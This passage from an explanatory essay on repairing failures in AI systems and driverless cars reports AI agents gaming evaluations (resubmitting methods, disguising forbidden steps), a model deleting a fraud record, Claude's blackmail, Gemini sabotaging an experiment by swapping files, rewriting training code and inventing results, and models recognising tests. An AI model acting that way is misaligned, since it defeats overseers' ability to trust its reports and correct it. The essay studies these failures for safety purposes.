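Even if everyone agrees that converting Bob is wrong, designers can't use the mathematics alone to decide which influence to forbid. The same numbers fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and comes to love playing, and most people would welcome that influence. Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. Designers could ask people in advance how they would be willing to change, and Carroll and colleagues agree that their model should represent such wishes more directly. This approach is limited, though, because people can change their minds, as Alice did after making her request in advance.

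Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their argument is strong against a single formula that works in every setting, but weaker against repairs to particular faults. OpenAI, for example, didn't need to know which of a user's future selves has authority in order to see that its chatbot shouldn't fuel people's anger.

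### How well does repair work now?

AI agents can now find some of these repairs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) with little human help.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further that August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They set teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores before trying again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

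Each result below is the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the best method closed. It combines three to five tests, and a method that fails to improve even one of them scores zero.

| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
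| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The best methods also improved scores on a test hidden from the agents, for all ten failures, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not carry over in this way. In a run where the researchers restricted either the training objective or the data, the objective mattered more.

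Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods per failure and could revise them after seeing results, whereas the humans couldn't revise theirs. Still, each agent cost only about $4 an hour.

The researchers then tried a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only those failures, so the result doesn't mean that the rest of Anthropic's alignment training was unnecessary.

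Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A repaired score over an unrepaired goal

All these results are scores, and the main risk of repair is that the score improves while the learned goal stays the same. Training against the test can cause this, but it can also happen when nobody has trained on anything like the test.

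A model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three common repairs for this problem. One was to dilute the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so that it made up 20% of the training data. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the rate was 22% when it was asked to answer in the form of a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

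Further training on good behaviour had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 helpful conversations, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code. After inoculation prompting, instructions similar in form to the training prompt could also bring the misconduct back, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning, as is probably the case when Anthropic uses the method.

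Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop users from triggering the misaligned behaviour. They replaced the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type, and removed the word before deployment. In one model trained on reckless sports advice, this reduced the rate of misaligned answers when the usual instruction was typed from 32% to 0.1%. But the method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and where it worked, it hid the behaviour instead of deleting it. Attackers with access to the model's weights could partly restore the behaviour in two of the three models.

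A model's opinions can mislead developers as well. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* succeeded by every direct measure. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, while models that had never seen the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers found the fault only by training the model further and watching how its behaviour changed. Chen and colleagues have not tested whether their ten repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

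## How should one choose and combine remedies?

A repair can pass every direct test and still leave the fault in place, so developers seldom want to depend on one remedy. Five questions can help them choose a combination.

1. Does the failure vanish when the developers restore the training conditions? If it does, it is a mismatch, and any of the four places to intervene might work. If it doesn't, keeping the system in familiar conditions won't help, and the fault lies in the objective or in a plain lack of skill.
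2. Is the reward right on the failing cases? If it is, adding such cases to training should help. If it isn't, the developers have to change the reward first, or the new cases will teach the wrong thing.
3. Can the developers produce those cases for training? If they can, broader training is the natural choice. Otherwise they may have to teach the behaviour some other way, such as through explanations, and keep the system away from those cases for now.
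4. Can the operators enforce a boundary round the failing cases? If they can, they should limit use there. If only the system can tell where the boundary lies, they need an input check, or a wider boundary that they can enforce without its help.
5. Does the system influence that boundary, or the people and data inside it? If it does, the operators need controls that it can't affect, and the objective must not reward it for the influence.

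### How far to trust the answers

The census researchers could run one fixed model on new records from either state, so they knew that its extra errors came with the move to Maryland. That comparison isn't possible for a recommender whose readers have already changed. Language models pose a different problem, since they may behave well in the restored conditions only because they recognise that they are being tested.

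The reward is easier to check. Developers can take a failing case, write the response they wanted and score both responses with the reward. One case where the bad response scores higher is enough to prove the reward wrong, but a case where the good response scores higher shows little about other cases. Developers also need judges who don't share the reward's fault, since the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its launch seemed to like it.

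It is usually easy to tell whether a simulator can generate a case, but much harder to tell whether the staged case will teach what a real one would. People can test a boundary by trying to get through it. If they succeed, the boundary is inadequate, but a more capable system might succeed even where they fail.

Influence is the hardest to judge. Judging it takes a comparison group and perhaps several months, and a reassuring result may not last, because a stronger version of the system may exploit an incentive that a weaker one did not.

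The table compares the remedies. The speeds are rough guesses for a large company that runs its own system.

| Remedy | Precondition | Speed | Reversibility | What it leaves unfixed | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Operators can enforce the boundary without the system's judgement | Hours or days | Easy to lift | The system itself | Failures inside the boundary, or a growing list of exceptions |
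| Input check | Dangerous inputs look unfamiliar, and the system has a safe response | Days or weeks | Easy to switch off | Failures on inputs that look familiar | Flags rise sharply, or reviewers approve nearly everything |
| Broader training | The reward is right, and the new cases separate the intended goal from the proxy | Weeks or months | Developers can restore the old version | Cases that nobody produced | Good scores on trained cases, poor ones on cases kept out of training |
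| Retraining on recent data | Enough of the data doesn't depend on the system | Weeks, then repeatedly | Developers can restore the old version, but not the old users | Any influence that the data already reflect | Successive versions keep changing, or the outputs narrow |
| Repair of the objective | Someone can say what the system should do in the failing cases | Weeks or months | Developers can restore the old version | A wrong goal that the tests don't reveal | Scores improve, but the misconduct returns when prompts change form |

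Ownership also affects how quickly a company can apply a remedy. Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the April flood. It told NHTSA that it had no owners to notify because it owned all the cars. A carmaker that had sold its cars would have been slower to restrict them.

### When more of the tasks are unfamiliar

In the earlier detector example, 2% of 10,000 tasks were unfamiliar. Suppose the company enters a new market and that share rises to 20%, while the system and the detector stay the same. The last two rows below add a repair, broader training, which cuts the failure rate on unfamiliar tasks from 10% to 1%.

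| Unfamiliar tasks | Repaired? | Detector? | Failures | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | No | about 30 | 0 |
| 2% | No | Yes | about 13 | 650 |
| 20% | No | No | 208 | 0 |
| 20% | No | Yes | about 48 | 2,000 |
| 20% | Yes | No | 28 | 0 |
| 20% | Yes | Yes | about 12 | 2,000 |

The detector is now more efficient, refusing about 12 tasks for each failure it prevents, compared with about 40 before. But 48 failures remain, more than the company had at the start with no detector, and the company now turns away a fifth of its work. If its staff can handle only 1,000 refused tasks, the other 1,000 will wait or go through unchecked.

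The case for repair has changed more. At the old share of unfamiliar tasks, the extra training would have prevented 18 failures. Now it would prevent 180 and may cost about the same. After the repair, the detector prevents only about 16 further failures, with about 120 refusals for each one. That could still be worthwhile for a car in a flood, but for most work the company should now loosen the threshold or refit the detector so that it treats the new market as familiar.

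The company can notice the change without knowing which tasks are unfamiliar. If u is the unfamiliar share, the detector flags 0.8u + 0.05(1 − u) of all tasks, so the flagged share rises from 6.5% to 20% as u goes from 2% to 20%. This formula holds only while the detector still catches 80% of unfamiliar tasks. If the new market brings a kind of task that the detector tends to miss, the rise in flags will understate the rise in danger.

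### A driverless car in a flood

The same cars handle ordinary wet streets every day, so flooding is clearly the condition that matters here. It is less clear whether their priorities are right in a flood. The car in the April incident kept going after it had detected the water, so its software may have misjudged the depth or given the water too little weight compared with the risk of stopping on a fast road. Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its filing. Its engineers can investigate by replaying the incident and comparing how the software scored each option.

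Developers can produce floods for training, at some expense. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, says Waymo will probably need more simulation and a lot of driving, some of it with a person at the wheel (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Transport Topics).

A narrow boundary is hard to enforce. Waymo plans around National Weather Service alerts, but the car that got stuck in Atlanta on 20 May reached the water before the service issued any flash flood alert. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer.

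The same newspaper describes a passenger whose taxi got stuck three times. The first time, it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a member of staff had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. An input check helps only if the response it triggers is safe, and in the first incident the taxi got stuck because it pulled over.

Driverless cars don't cause floods, which settles the question about influence. The answers to the other questions support a wide limit, such as closing the service when heavy rain is likely, while engineers work on how the cars recognise and respond to water.

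### A recommender that shifts its readers

The answers are different for the news recommender. The company can't restore its original readers, so it has to rely on a comparison group. The reward is wrong on the failing cases because it gives full credit for clicks that the recommender gained by changing what people like. Broader training could therefore make matters worse.

A limit by age or country is easy to enforce but does not change that influence, so the objective needs repair. In the meantime, the company can cap how often the recommender shows a person the same type of story.

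The comparison can show with reasonable confidence that readers changed, but the company still has to decide which changes were bad before it can write the new objective. It should also try each new version on a small share of its readers first, since going back to an old version won't undo the changes in those readers.

### An agent whose safety training lacked tool use

Claude's blackmail looks like a mismatch, but adding agent scenarios to its safety training might not be enough to fix it, because the reward was also unreliable on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to choose good example answers worked even less well than filtering out bad behaviour, which brought only a modest improvement. They think this preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such a dilemma. That helps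 explain why better answers improved Claude's behaviour much more than extra situations did.

Anthropic could produce thousands of the failing cases, but later models often recognised them as tests. Operators can enforce some boundaries firmly, for example by withholding a password. Whether the agent can influence a boundary depends on how capable it is and whom it can write to.

A model that misses a harm also needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and goes ahead, as Lynch and colleagues point out. In one run of their fraud test, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of the founder's suspicious payment. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. A prompt to check for signs of fraud might help a model that overlooks them, but it would do little about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decided that open resistance would fail and looked for a subtler way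 to stop the experiment.

Gemini's sabotage worked because the training program loaded whatever file it found in a certain folder, without checking that it matched the approved one. Such a check would have blocked this method whatever the model's motives were, but not the others Gemini used in further runs, such as rewriting the training code and inventing the expected results.

### Limit, repair, then widen

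In all three cases, the operators should limit the system's use at once, repair it while the limit is in place, and widen its use only after it passes tests on situations they did not use in the repair.

Limiting where the system operates comes first because it doesn't require a diagnosis. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, but its safety board still needed more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later, according to NHTSA (2026). If the cars had stayed on freeways in the meantime, the public would have been at risk while Waymo investigated. A crude initial limit is acceptable, and operators can narrow it as they learn more.

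Keeping the limit in place during the repair also gives developers time to correct a mistaken diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues describe what has become Anthropic's standard process. Its researchers propose a cause, run experiments to check it, and evaluate solutions on a test they have kept out of training. Without that separate test, they could mistake a better score for better behaviour. They then apply the best solution to a large training run and watch for unexpected effects.

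The sequence most easily goes wrong at the widening step. Waymo began to return its cars to the freeways nine days after it started installing the June update, and in the autumn they entered closed lanes again. Developers can estimate how many tests they need. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations of that kind is below about 3/n. To show that the repaired system in the example fails on less than 1% of unfamiliar tasks, they would need about 300 tests without a failure. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario, which is enough to find a common fault, but a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

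The formula covers only situations like those in the test. The cars' tests should therefore include a burst main on a dry day as well as more of the storms the engineers used for the repair. It also makes sense to widen in steps, say one city or one permission at a time, to limit the damage from any failure the tests missed.

### Should the limits come off?

A temporary limit can become a permanent substitute for repair. Once the incidents stop, the operator has less reason to spend money fixing the cause, and the people who lose the service may have no say. Smith thinks a pause was right for Waymo in the short term, but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because everyone else has to. San Antonio had already been without the service for about a month when Waymo paused it in four other cities.

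Regulators can push against this. When Waymo reported its flood recall with only an interim remedy, NHTSA (2026) marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing the final remedy. Operators without such a regulator could do something similar by recording, when they impose a limit, which tests the system must pass to lift it and when they will next report on the repair.

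Other critics worry instead that nobody can verify the repair, so they think the limits should stay. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern in March about Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's ability to recognise tests may have weakened the evidence from them.

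This objection is strong for capable agents but weak for cars. A car doesn't recognise a test flood and drive more carefully, so enough good results should count in its favour. Operators should keep any limit on an agent that has few drawbacks, such as a withheld password, however good the agent's scores become. When a limit has serious drawbacks, the choice is harder and should depend partly on how much harm one missed fault could do. Operators also need to verify that the limits on an agent work, since the next model may find a way round them.

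### What safety rests on now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these remedies in one argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment of a kind Anthropic hasn't found. If they do have such misalignment, the report considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

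METR published a review of this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

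The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Its main point also fits what Anthropic's researchers say. Kutasov and colleagues write that models are not yet so capable that a fault like the tendency to blackmail would be catastrophic, and that their methods can't rule out situations where Claude would choose to do catastrophic harm.

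Limited capability isn't in the table of remedies because nobody applies it as one, and developers are working hard to remove it. Capability may already be less limited. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the models of mid-July, but those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The risk report lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow. An operator who gives a new model the same permissions as the old one may therefore be taking a larger risk, and should check again whether the boundary holds and whether the model can influence it.
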